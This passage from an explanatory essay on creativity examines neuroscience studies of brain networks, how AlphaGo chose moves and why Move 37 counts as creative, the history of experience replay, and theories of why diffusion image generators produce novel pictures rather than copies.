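The paper's statistics also don't match the test it describes. That test is a paired one, which ranks the nine patients by how much their scores changed and adds up the ranks of those who changed in one direction. The numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 45, so the total can't be higher than that, yet the paper reports 75. It also reports P < 0.001, but the lowest value a two-sided test could give is 2 in 512, or about 0.004, if all nine patients changed in the same direction. Most of the originality results fit a test for two unrelated groups of nine, so the researchers may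 have run that one by mistake. The effect could still be significant under the right test, but readers can't tell from the published figures.

The experiment had no sham stimulation and no control site outside the DMN. Scores recovered in the third block, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the drop. However, the stimulated block seems to have used the same four objects for everyone, and people may give duller answers for some objects. Four of the 13 patients did the tasks without stimulation, and their scores on those objects could be used to check this.

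Bartoli and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differ from the earlier study's. They stimulated mostly the middle of the frontal lobes, on either side of the brain, while Shofty's team stimulated the outer surface of the left side. Bartoli's team also used shorter pulses and a different scoring method. Any of these differences could matter, but each study had only nine patients with a DMN target, so the disagreement could also be due to chance. Disrupting the DMN plausibly affects how people do on the AUT, but nobody yet knows which part of creative thinking it affects.

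Both teams also suggest that the current may simply interfere with memory. People who can't easily remember things about cups will think of fewer uses for a cup, or more obvious ones. If so, the experiments have found an ability that creative people need but that isn't specific to creativity.

### Switching and coupling

Scanning studies can be far larger than stimulation studies, which are limited to the few people having open-skull surgery. *Dynamic switching between brain networks predicts creative ability* (Chen, Kenett and colleagues, 2025) combined ten samples from Austria, Canada, China, Japan and the United States, 2,433 people in all. The participants rested in a scanner while the researchers measured how often the relationship between the default mode network and the executive control network changed. The number of changes predicted how well people did on tests of divergent thinking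 (coming up with many different ideas), but not their general intelligence.

Beautiful Minds' *Creative Thinking and the Balanced Brain* explains that the researchers counted switches between periods when the two networks worked separately and periods when they worked together. These were not switches between generating ideas and criticizing them. The people in the main study took the creativity tests outside the scanner, so they weren't trying to think of anything while being scanned.

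Chen and colleagues also found an inverted U, in which people with a moderate balance between the separate and cooperating states did best and people at either extreme did worse. In a second experiment with 31 people, they found the same curve, and more switching when participants thought of creative uses for objects than when they did a control task.

The abstract gives no effect size, and a sample of 2,433 people is big enough to detect very weak relationships. A correlation of just 0.04 would be statistically significant, but it would account for less than 0.2% of the differences between people. Strong correlations are rare in this kind of research. *Functional transition rate of the default mode network* cites an analysis of thousands of people in which the strongest correlation between a brain measure and behaviour was 0.16, which accounts for about 2.6% of the differences. The correlation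 for switching could be higher than that, but "reliably predicted" doesn't mean it is strong.

*Enhancing creativity with covert neurofeedback* (Luchini, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether cooperation between the networks makes people more creative by trying to increase it. The researchers shone near-infrared light through the scalp to measure blood oxygen, and used feedback to reward participants whenever activity in a DMN hub and an ECN hub became more closely coupled. Participants didn't know which brain activity the feedback was training. Fifteen people had this training, and another 15 were trained the same way on the DMN hub and a region involved in movement.

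About a day later, the group trained on the DMN and ECN showed more coupling between the two networks during a creative task, and their ideas were more original. The other group got faster at a task that required responding to some signals and ignoring others. This is a better control than either stimulation study had, because both groups received feedback and each improved at something different. If motivation or practice alone had made people more original, both groups should have become more original. But fifteen people per group is very few, and the abstract doesn't include the size of the increase in originality.

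Luchini and colleagues could raise originality through training without knowing what the participants had learned to do differently, and the participants didn't know either. A teacher might find such training useful, but an engineer who wants to build the same ability into a machine has no DMN hub to reward and would need to know what the extra coupling does.

### When the frontal lobes deteriorate

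Researchers can also study people with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front of the brain and disrupts both the DMN and the ECN. The Paris Brain Institute's *How the architecture of the prefrontal cortex shapes our creativity* (2026) describes a study, led by the neurologists Victor Altmayer and Emmanuelle Volle, of 27 people with this disease and 29 healthy people.

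They focused on the rostral prefrontal cortex, the area just behind the forehead, where the two networks meet. Its connections change gradually from the middle of the brain, where they mostly lead to the DMN, to the sides, where they mostly lead to the ECN. The more the connections at the two ends differed, the better people did when they deliberately tried to think of creative ideas. Patients had lost some of this difference and were less creative.

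According to the abstract of *A rostral prefrontal mediolateral gradient predicts creativity in frontotemporal dementia*, damage near the middle of the rostral prefrontal cortex mainly affected the ability to think of distant associations, while damage towards the sides mainly affected the ability to combine associations. That suggests two separate operations, which is more useful to a designer than identifying a single region for "creativity". But dementia affects many abilities at once. When patients and healthy people are analysed together, two measures can also correlate just because patients score lower on both, so the relationship within each group is more informative.

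People did better with more coupling in the neurofeedback study, with a moderate balance in the switching study, and with more distinct networks in the dementia study. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers measured different things and two networks can be distinct but still communicate. But the claim that creativity depends on a balance between the networks is too vague for an engineer to build from, since it fits all three results and would have fitted several others too.

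Some patients with this disease also take up painting or other arts for the first time, even though such patients tend to do worse on creativity tests. *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease* (Kutsche, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. The researchers collected results from 36 fMRI studies with 857 participants, which reported 415 active spots scattered across the brain. They then used scans from 1,000 other people to see what each study's spots connected to, and found that 86% of the studies fitted a common circuit. When activity at those spots went up, activity in the right frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, tended to go down.

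Kutsche and colleagues speculate that the right frontal pole limits creativity, perhaps by making people censor themselves, and that damage there removes this limit. In an older study they reanalysed, people with damage to the frontal pole did better than healthy people on one creativity task, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

This seems to conflict with the Paris study, which found that damage in much the same part of the brain makes people less creative. Both findings could be right if the damage makes people less inhibited but also worse at deliberately searching for ideas. Someone with this damage could then paint a lot but do badly on a test of combining words in original ways. If so, "creativity" covers at least two abilities, one of which can improve while the other gets worse, and an AI designer would have to decide which one to copy.

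### From where and when to how

These findings can be sorted using the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr, in his 1982 book *Vision*, argued that any information-processing system can be understood: what problem it solves, what steps it follows, and what physical parts carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, solves the problem of adding prices. It might add the digits from right to left and carry the tens, using either gears or transistors. You could map every gear that moves during a sale and still not know the rule for carrying. Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

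Most of the experiments above are about the physical level. They locate regions that are active, or that people need, when they think of unusual uses for things. Some also show when the regions are active. Bartoli and colleagues recorded from electrodes in their patients, which follow changes much faster than fMRI can. Activity in the DMN and the control network was similar while patients looked at an object and thought about it, then diverged once they began to answer aloud. That would fit cooperation during the thinking stage, but the researchers point out that they didn't measure communication between the networks.

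A machine based on the two-network hypothesis would have a generator and a critic. Engineers didn't need brain scans to come up with that design, since the psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought as blind variation and selective retention in 1960, about 40 years before neuroscientists named the default mode network. Some AI designers now cite the brain networks. *Artificial Creativity*, for example, assigns association to the default mode network and evaluation to the executive network, though it distinguishes analogies that are useful for design from literal claims about biology.

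Even this division of labour is too simple. Altmayer says that the DMN also takes part in deliberate attempts to connect ideas, and *The role of the default mode network in creativity* (2025) lists its contribution to evaluating ideas as a promising research direction. *Human brain network control of creativity* used recordings from inside the brain and found that DMN activity distinguished creative thinking from arithmetic, but that activity in the dorsal attention network tracked how good people's ideas were from moment to moment. A design copied from the two-network diagram would omit the dorsal attention network.

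The difficult choices in building such a machine are algorithmic. The engineer has to decide how to represent an idea, how to get from one idea to the next, how to score an idea nobody has had before, and when to stop. The inverted U suggests that a moderate balance is best between periods when two brain networks work separately and periods when they work together. Nobody knows how to convert that balance into the number of ideas a program should generate before its critic evaluates them. An engineer could try different numbers and pick the best, which would be the engineering route.

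*Category fluency and creative potential in semantic aphasia* describes a psychological theory in which people reach creative answers in two ways. Activation can spread through a network of related concepts until it reaches a distant one, or people can deliberately suppress the obvious answers. This theory is easy to turn into a program. For example, "brick" might have a link of strength 0.8 to "wall" and 0.5 to "heavy", and "heavy" might have a link of 0.4 to "anchor". The activation that reaches "anchor" is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, well below the 0.8 that reaches "wall", so the program chooses "wall". If it blocks "wall" and other ordinary uses, it may choose "anchor" instead.

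The program is far too simple, but it describes a process, and someone could run it and compare its answers with people's. Brain experiments can help test a theory like this, for example by checking whether damage to one region impairs suppression but leaves the spread of activation intact. The theory is about concepts and associations, and psychologists can develop much of it by asking people to come up with words.

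*Switching, fast and slow* comes closer to connecting the two levels. People in the study searched their memories for words, sometimes moving slowly within a cluster of related words and sometimes jumping quickly to a new cluster. Patterns of brain connectivity predicted how often each person stayed or jumped. To turn this into an algorithm, researchers would need the rule for when to jump. People might leave a cluster when new words start coming too slowly, which an experiment could test.

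Fukushima could turn Hubel and Wiesel's findings on vision into part of a machine because the findings specified an input, such as an edge at a certain angle, and an output, the cell's response. Brain scientists don't yet have a similar description of creativity. They know which regions become more coupled when someone thinks of using a brick as an anchor, but not what those regions compute from the idea of a brick.

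## AlphaGo: learning and search with some ideas from brain science

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player typically has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. In March 2016 the DeepMind program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game is still the standard example of machine creativity.

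AlphaGo is a good early example of the hybrid route. DeepMind published how it worked, and Demis Hassabis had studied imagination as a neuroscientist before he co-founded the company.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two main neural networks. The policy network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. The team trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it learned to predict the human player's next move 57% of the time. The value network predicts who will win from a given position.

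To train the value network, the team first improved a copy of the policy network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to repeat moves from games it won. The team then had this stronger network play 30 million games, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict the game's result from that position.

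The two networks guide a tree search, which explores possible continuations in a series of simulations:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each step until it reaches the edge of the part of the tree it has already explored.
2. It evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network gives a prediction, and a much faster and cruder policy plays the game out to the end. The program averages the two results.
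3. It adds this average to the record of every move on the path.
4. When time runs out, it plays whichever move it has visited most often from the current position.

The score in the first step is

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits to all moves from this position) ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the simulations that went through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the program has visited it, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus that favors moves with a high P and few visits. It shrinks as visits increase, so the choice eventually depends mainly on Q.

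Suppose there are only two moves, c is 1, and an untried move's Q counts as 0. The policy network gives A 90% and B 10%, but B is better, because simulations through A average 0.1 and simulations through B average 0.5. If the program starts with A, it chooses A for the first 12 simulations. By then A's score has fallen to 0.1 + 0.9 × √12 ÷ 13, or about 0.34, and B's has risen to 0.1 × √12, or about 0.35. The program tries B, gets 0.5, and B's score rises to 0.68. It then stays with B until B has 26 visits to A's 12. If the search stopped there, the program would play B, despite the policy network's preference for A.

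If B's probability were one in ten thousand, the program would run about a million simulations before it first tried B. Raising c to 5 would cut that to about 58,000, but the program would also waste more simulations on bad moves.

AlphaGo combines a generator with a critic that steers it throughout the search. The team found that the two parts need different training. The network that imitated people worked better as the generator than the stronger network trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The critic worked better when it was trained on the stronger network's games.

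### Move 37

Move 37 was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally make this move closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it tends to give the opponent too much secure territory. One of the English-language commentators thought Move 37 was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and he lost the game.

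According to a caption on Google Arts & Culture, no experienced human would have played move 37, and AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose it. That figure came from a network trained to predict human moves, so it wasn't AlphaGo's estimate of how good the move was. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the move must have had a very high Q to overcome such a low starting probability. This is right but incomplete. A high Q can only help once the search has tried the move, so the exploration bonus mattered too.

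Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo and was at the match in Seoul. He said the move was not a human move, and called it beautiful. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

These judgements carry some weight because they come from people who could tell a good move from a strange one. They would carry more if the players hadn't known who won, and DeepMind chose a flattering quotation. Humans can also find moves this unlikely. Lee won the fourth game after playing a move that AlphaGo had also given about a one in ten thousand chance of being played.

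### Where the parts came from

AlphaGo's networks were made of artificial neurons, an idea that came from 1940s research on how nerve cells might compute. The networks were also convolutional, following the design that Fukushima based on Hubel and Wiesel's recordings. The program treated the board as a 19-by-19 image.

Reinforcement learning came partly from the study of animal learning. In their 2017 review, Hassabis et al. point to second-order conditioning. If a dog learns that a bell signals food, and then that a light signals the bell, it will start responding to the light even though the light has never come directly before food. Temporal difference learning explains this because the animal can learn from a change in its prediction of food, before any food arrives.

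The review also says that temporal difference methods "and related techniques" supplied the core technology for expert play at Go. AlphaGo relied mainly on the related techniques. The team trained its value network on the final results of complete games, which temporal difference learning doesn't need. AlphaGo did use reinforcement learning, but its networks didn't learn by temporal difference learning, the method most closely tied to animal experiments.

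Tree search came from computer science. Programmers had long used search to play chess, and in 2006 researchers published Monte Carlo tree search, the version AlphaGo built on. It estimates how good a position is by playing many games from it. Silver and colleagues remark that AlphaGo's selective search is perhaps closer to human play than the search in the chess program Deep Blue, which examined thousands of times more positions. But they mention this resemblance only after describing the results, and none of the 38 references in the main article is a study of the brain.

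AlphaGo therefore counts as a hybrid mainly because it uses ideas that engineers had borrowed from brain science decades earlier and then heavily reworked. Nothing in the paper suggests that DeepMind borrowed any more.

### Imagination and the hippocampus

Hassabis's own research could have been a source of new ideas. People need the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, to form new memories of events. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (2007), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues asked whether people also need the hippocampus to imagine things that never happened.

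The study compared five men with amnesia, whose damage seemed to be confined to the hippocampus on both sides, with ten healthy men of similar age, education and IQ. Each man heard ten short prompts, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay, and described each scene in as much detail as he could, with a card on the desk to remind him of the prompt. He was supposed to invent the scenes rather than recall real events.

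The researchers scored the richness of each description from 0 to 60. The patients averaged 27.54 and the healthy men 45.06 (P = 0.002). The patients' scenes tended to be a collection of separate images rather than a single place. On an index of how well the scene held together, the patients averaged 0.10 and the healthy men 3.68. The researchers gave one patient photographs, sounds and smells, in case his only difficulty was thinking of what belongs on a beach, but he did no better. They concluded that the hippocampus may supply the spatial setting that holds the details together.

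The study had only five patients, and one did as well as the healthy men, possibly because part of his hippocampus still worked. The main scorer knew who was a patient, but a second scorer who didn't know rated descriptions by one patient and one healthy man and largely agreed. The gap between the groups is big enough that biased scoring probably doesn't explain all of it, and the patients themselves said their scenes were fragmented.

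The study provides less evidence about creativity than its title suggests. The researchers chose ordinary scenes so that the results would depend as little as possible on how creative each man was. They tested whether people could build a scene at all. A creative person may need that ability, but it is very different from having a good new idea.

Ten years later, Hassabis et al. described imagination as a kind of simulation in which people recombine familiar elements into scenes they have never experienced and use these scenes to plan. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, its hippocampus shows bursts of activity resembling the activity it would later show along each path, as if the rat were trying out the paths in advance. Hassabis et al. connect this to AlphaGo, which also searches through possible futures before choosing a move.

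The comparison is reasonable, but AlphaGo's search can't have come from the 2007 study, because Monte Carlo tree search had already been published. AlphaGo's task was also much easier, since the rules of Go determine exactly what position follows each move, and its simulations were never wrong about that. Someone imagining a difficult conversation has to rely on a rough model learned from experience. Hassabis et al. recognize this gap and say engineers still need to find out how a machine could learn such models itself. They hope the flexibility and recombination in human planning will help them build a "truly creative" agent.

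### Did experience replay come from the brain?

The review's most specific claim about borrowing from brain science concerns an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. It used experience replay, in which the program stores past moments of play and keeps training on random samples of them. According to Hassabis et al., theories of how the brain's memory systems work together "directly inspired" this method. In those theories, the hippocampus records events quickly and replays them during rest, and the slower-learning cortex gradually absorbs them. Other researchers have made a similar claim, for instance in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*.

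Experience replay is older than DeepMind. Lin named the method in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992) and tested it on a simulated creature that had to find food and avoid enemies. Lin wanted to make learning more efficient. Ordinary reinforcement learning used each experience once and then discarded it, which was wasteful when some experiences were rare or painful to obtain. Lin's reference list contains no studies of replay in the hippocampus.

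Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, reviews the neuroscience history. David Marr proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus stores memories temporarily and passes them on, and György Buzsáki published a related two-stage theory in 1989. Also in 1989, Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson reported that hippocampal cells that had been active while a rat explored were more active when it slept. In 1994, two years after Lin's paper, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published the first evidence that groups of cells repeat their joint activity.

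So the theory and the first hints came before the algorithm, and the convincing evidence came after it. Lin found that replay spreads credit faster when the program goes through a sequence backwards, before neuroscientists reported backward replay in rats. If an animal finds food at the end of a path, backward replay updates the last step first, then the step before it, so a single pass can spread credit for the food all the way to the start. David Foster and Wilson reported in 2006 that resting rats replay their paths in reverse. Buzsáki's theory had predicted this, but there is no sign that Lin knew. *Model-Based and Model-Free Replay Mechanisms for Reinforcement Learning in Neurorobotics* (Massi, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2022) also traces the technique to Lin, and describes how neuroscientists later compared the engineers' versions with recordings from rats.

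The brain could still have inspired DeepMind to adopt an old method. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the team gave an engineering reason for replay: consecutive frames of a game are very similar, and training on them in order makes learning inefficient and sometimes unstable. In a fuller version published in *Nature* in 2015, the team called the method biologically inspired. DeepMind employed neuroscientists who knew the theories well, so both accounts may be true. But "directly inspired" fits the decision to use replay better than the invention of replay.

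AlphaGo's designers also ran into the problem of training on examples that were too similar. Successive positions in a Go game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so a value network trained on whole games memorized the results instead of learning to judge positions. The designers solved this by taking only one position from each game, without any reference to memory in animals.

Research on replay may have more to offer to AI in future. *Replay in biological and artificial neural networks* (Kurth-Nelson and Dabney, 2019) describes an experiment in which people learned a rule for how objects go together, then saw the objects in a scrambled order. While they rested in a scanner, their brain activity ran through the objects in the order that followed the rule, although they had never seen them in that order. Most AI systems that used replay played back events as they had happened.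 A machine that rearranged its experience would be doing something closer to imagination, but engineers would still have to work out how the brain finds the right order.

Hassabis et al. give a better example of borrowing in elastic weight consolidation, a method that helps a network learn a new task without forgetting an old one. Neuroscientists had already found that some connections in the brain become harder to change after an animal learns something, which seems to protect the memory. The method similarly slows changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier task. Hassabis et al. also admit that engineers have rarely found finished solutions in neuroscience, and have more often found useful questions and a place to start.

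### From the algorithm to dopamine

The clearest success in this exchange was an idea that moved from AI to neuroscience. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys that received juice shortly after a signal. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived, but after training they fired at the signal instead. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped when it was due.

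Temporal difference learning predicts all three results. If we count the juice as a reward of 1 and ignore the discount for delay, the error is the reward plus the new prediction, minus the old one. Before training, the monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. After training, the signal raises the prediction from 0 to 1, producing an error of 1. The expected juice then produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. If no juice comes, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

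Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague set out this explanation in 1997, and it became one of the leading theories of what dopamine does. Neuroscientists could compare their recordings with an equation that Sutton and Barto had already worked out. This is good evidence that AI helps people understand brains, and Hassabis et al. call the exchange between AI and neuroscience a "virtuous circle".

### Learning without human games

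AlphaGo's policy network had learned from human players, so a sceptic could credit them with part of its creativity. DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, began with random play and knew only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it taught itself. A single network suggested moves and predicted winners, and a tree search used these predictions to choose better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The network then learned to predict the search's choices and the games' actual winners, which made the next round of search stronger.

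After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Much of that margin came from a better network design, so it doesn't measure how much the human games had held AlphaGo back. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same algorithm and network design, but also learned from human games and used some hand-built features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89 games to 11.

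The team also trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. These discoveries matter more for the question of creativity than the match scores do, because repeated discoveries are harder to attribute to luck than one surprising move.

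AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it still used convolutional networks and reinforcement learning, which include ideas from brain science. DeepMind showed that a machine could find new Go strategies without human examples, but didn't settle whether anyone could have designed that machine without the earlier research on vision and animal learning.

### Which kind of creativity

Move 37 is exploratory creativity in Boden's sense, because AlphaGo found it by searching within the rules of Go. You could call it transformational if you treat the habits of professional players as the rules, since it broke one of those habits and professionals changed their own style after studying AlphaGo's games. But AlphaGo's weights stayed fixed during the match, and it had no rule against fifth-line shoulder hits. It only assigned the move a low probability, which its search could outweigh. Hassabis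 has asked for more than a brilliant move: he wants a system that could invent a game as good as Go.

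## Image generators: novelty from an imperfect model

DeepMind trained AlphaGo to win, which rewarded good new moves. The training of an image generator doesn't reward novelty in this way. Developers train it to remove noise from existing pictures, and a generator that did this perfectly would only reproduce those pictures. Real generators also produce new ones. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023) gives the example of OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which drew goldfish slurping Coca-Cola on a beach, a combination very unlikely to appear in any of its training pictures.

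### From ink in water to pictures

DALL·E 2 uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. Haddadi, Monfared and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Diffusion Generative Models Secretly Calculate Attentions*, still call diffusion the dominant design for image generation.

The idea comes from physics. A drop of ink in water starts as a blob whose shape is hard to describe mathematically. Once the ink has spread through the glass, it is easy to describe, because the water is equally blue everywhere. Physicists can also describe every stage in between and, by taking small enough steps, run the mathematics backwards from the simple state to the complicated one.

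Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, did the same with pictures. They repeatedly added a little Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, to every pixel until only noise remained, and trained a neural network to reverse the steps. The reverse of a very small Gaussian step is also Gaussian, so the network only has to learn the average and spread of each reverse step. Going from noise to a finished picture in a single step has no such simple form.

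The early results were crude. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein remembers squinting at a coloured blob and thinking it looked like a truck. In 2019 Yang Song, a doctoral student who hadn't heard of diffusion models, published a closely related method. Jonathan Ho combined the two approaches in 2020 and matched or beat every rival on one measure of picture quality. The next year, Ho and others used language models to guide image generation with text.

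To prepare a training example, the program mixes a picture with noise:

noisy picture = √a × original picture + √(1 − a) × noise

Here a is 1 for a clean picture and 0 for pure noise. The network receives the noisy picture and estimates the noise, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time.

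### Why a perfect model would copy

At every step, the program has to compute how to change each pixel. The best direction is the one in which the noisy picture becomes more probable fastest, which researchers call the score. A network that estimates the noise as well as possible has in effect learned the score, because the score points away from the expected noise.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the ideal score for a finite set of training pictures:

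ideal score = sum over all training pictures of p × (√a × training picture − current picture) ÷ (1 − a)

For each training picture, p is the probability that the current noisy picture started out as that one. It is proportional to exp(−d² ÷ 2(1 − a)), where d is the distance between the current picture and √a times the training picture. So every training picture pulls the current picture towards itself, with the closest ones pulling hardest.

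Suppose the training set contains two pictures of one pixel each, a black one with the value −1 and a white one with the value 1. If the current pixel is 0.3 when a is 0.5, p is about 70% for white and 30% for black. If the program follows the ideal score, the pixel reaches about 0.69 when a is 0.9, and p for white is then above 99.999%. The pixel finishes at exactly 1, a copy of the white training picture.

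The same feedback operates in pictures with a million pixels. Moving closer to one training picture raises its p, which strengthens its pull, until the others hardly matter. Giulio Biroli, a physicist who works on AI, says of image generators in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025), "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize."

"Perfectly" here means perfectly for the training set. Developers would rather have a perfect model of the much wider range of pictures that the training set samples, because it would constantly produce new pictures. They can't get one just by collecting more examples, since, as Kamb and Ganguli point out, the number needed grows exponentially with the size of the picture. The network therefore has to depart from a perfect fit to the training set in a useful way.

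### A mosaic of patches

Mason Kamb, a graduate student at Stanford, was interested in how embryos take shape. Cells respond to their neighbours without any overall plan, and occasionally a hand grows an extra finger. Early AI pictures often showed people with extra fingers, and Kamb suspected a similar cause.

Many diffusion models use convolutional networks, which have two constraints. The first is locality, which means the network's output for a pixel depends only on the pixels around it. The second is translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input picture shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same detectors everywhere. These constraints keep a network from learning the ideal score, in which p depends on the whole picture and the position of everything in it.

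Kamb and Surya Ganguli worked out the best score a network could learn under each constraint. With equivariance alone, the network could produce only shifted copies of training pictures. With locality alone, each pixel has its own set of probabilities, calculated from the patch around it. Different corners of the new picture can therefore follow different training pictures, but each patch must stay in its original position. With both constraints, any patch of any training picture can appear anywhere in the new picture.

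The formula is almost the same, except that the sum runs over all training patches instead of all training pictures, and the program measures distance only within the patch. Kamb and Ganguli also proved that if the process settles down, every pixel in the finished picture has exactly the value of the central pixel in whichever training patch best matches the pixel's surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

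Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. A finished picture then has to obey one rule, which is that every pixel has the same colour as most of the patch around it. (Patches at an edge wrap round to the opposite side.)

A vertical white stripe one pixel wide breaks the rule, because each of its pixels has three white pixels and six black ones in its patch. Stripes at least two pixels wide follow the rule, since every pixel then has at least six of its own colour in its patch. On an 8-by-8 grid there are 40 ways to draw one black and one white vertical stripe, and 4 ways to draw two of each. Horizontal stripes add another 44, so a model that should have produced two pictures can produce at least 88 more. On a 32-by-32 grid, counting only straight stripes, it can produce about 9.7 million more.

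Having 9.7 million pictures of stripes isn't useful, but a set of photographs contains far more varied patches. Neighbouring patches overlap, so they have to fit together, which makes the mosaic look right close up. The model is joining familiar things, in this case bits of pictures, which is combinational creativity in Boden's sense.

### How well the theory predicts real networks

In the version of the method Kamb and Ganguli used, the starting noise completely determined the finished picture, so they could give a trained network and their equations the same noise and compare the results pixel by pixel. They tested two kinds of convolutional network on four sets of small pictures: handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and animals, and celebrities' faces. The median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the pictures, where 1 would be a perfect match.

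Here r² measures how closely the pixel values in each predicted picture agree with the network's. Quanta Magazine describes the result as identical outputs with an average accuracy of 90%, which wrongly suggests that nine pictures out of ten were the same. The result is still very impressive, because the equations predicted individual new pictures rather than just the sort of picture a network would make. The theory did need some measurements from the networks, because the researchers had to find out how large a patch each network used at each stage.

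For one of the networks trained on faces, locality without equivariance gave better predictions. That network's input covered the whole picture, including the borders, so it had enough information to determine each pixel's position. Position is useful for generating faces because eyes and mouths are in roughly the same places in every photo.

The theory also predicted mistakes. Networks trained on clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the equations produced the same errors from the same noise. Patches shrink as the picture forms, to less than about five pixels across in the late stages. The network then has no information about how many legs there are elsewhere when it draws one. This mechanism, which also lets a model combine parts of different pictures, can therefore produce the wrong number of limbs.

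Kamb and Ganguli's theory is much less successful with networks that include attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture affect one another. On 100 pictures from one such network, the median r² was 0.77. But even the ideal score, which can only copy, got 0.48 on the same pictures, so a fairly high r² doesn't guarantee that two pictures show the same thing. Most often, the network made a recognizable object that loosely followed the shapes in the predicted mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli's slides for a 2025 talk include a three-eyed dog from one of these networks, its eyes lined up with features in the mosaic.

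*Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to a convolutional network with a final attention layer. In this version, each patch is drawn towards similar patches elsewhere in the same picture as well as towards training patches. The researchers tested this on 4-by-4-pixel pictures made of four blocks. Colours were paired consistently within each picture, such as red with green and blue with yellow, but the pairs differed between pictures.

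The network kept the pairs consistent in 64.03% of its pictures with attention and 10.88% without it, while blocks chosen at random were consistent in 5.38%. This supports the idea that attention coordinates distant parts of a picture. However, the researchers designed these pictures to require that kind of coordination, and real photographs are much more complicated.

### Other explanations for the novelty

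Kamb and Ganguli trace locality to the design of convolutional networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, think it comes from the training images. Neighbouring pixels in a photo tend to be similar, so nearby pixels are usually the most useful for removing noise. The researchers found similar locality in the best possible linear denoiser, a much simpler program without convolution. They also used the correlations between pixels to write equations that matched a trained network's scores better than earlier hand-designed equations did.

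Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, show that the training pictures can't fully explain the novelty either. They trained several versions of one convolutional network on the same 1,000 photos of faces. The standard version, which has three pooling layers, produced new faces. Pooling layers shrink the picture inside the network, which widens the area that affects each pixel. A version with four pooling layers mostly copied the training photos, and one with two produced distorted faces. Making the network narrower blurred the results, even though each pixel still depended on an area of the same size.

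A network can produce new images without convolution. Levine and Weiss trained a plain network with no built-in locality on 1,000 photos. With 1,000 units in its hidden layer, it copied the photos. With 500 or 100 units, it produced new pictures, though with less detail, because it was too small to store everything.

Novelty also depends on when training stops. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) describes networks that are big enough to memorize their training pictures but learn to produce good new ones first. Developers who stop training between these two stages get new pictures from a network that would otherwise have ended up copying. This fits a remark in the abstract of *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, a later talk by Kamb, that the patch theory also predicts the behavior of more powerful models early in their training.

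These explanations are compatible. A network can fail to learn the ideal score because of its design, its size or a short training run, and the training pictures affect what it learns instead. For simple convolutional networks, Kamb and Ganguli have the most convincing evidence, but Biroli is probably right that their explanation is important but incomplete.

### What brain science contributed

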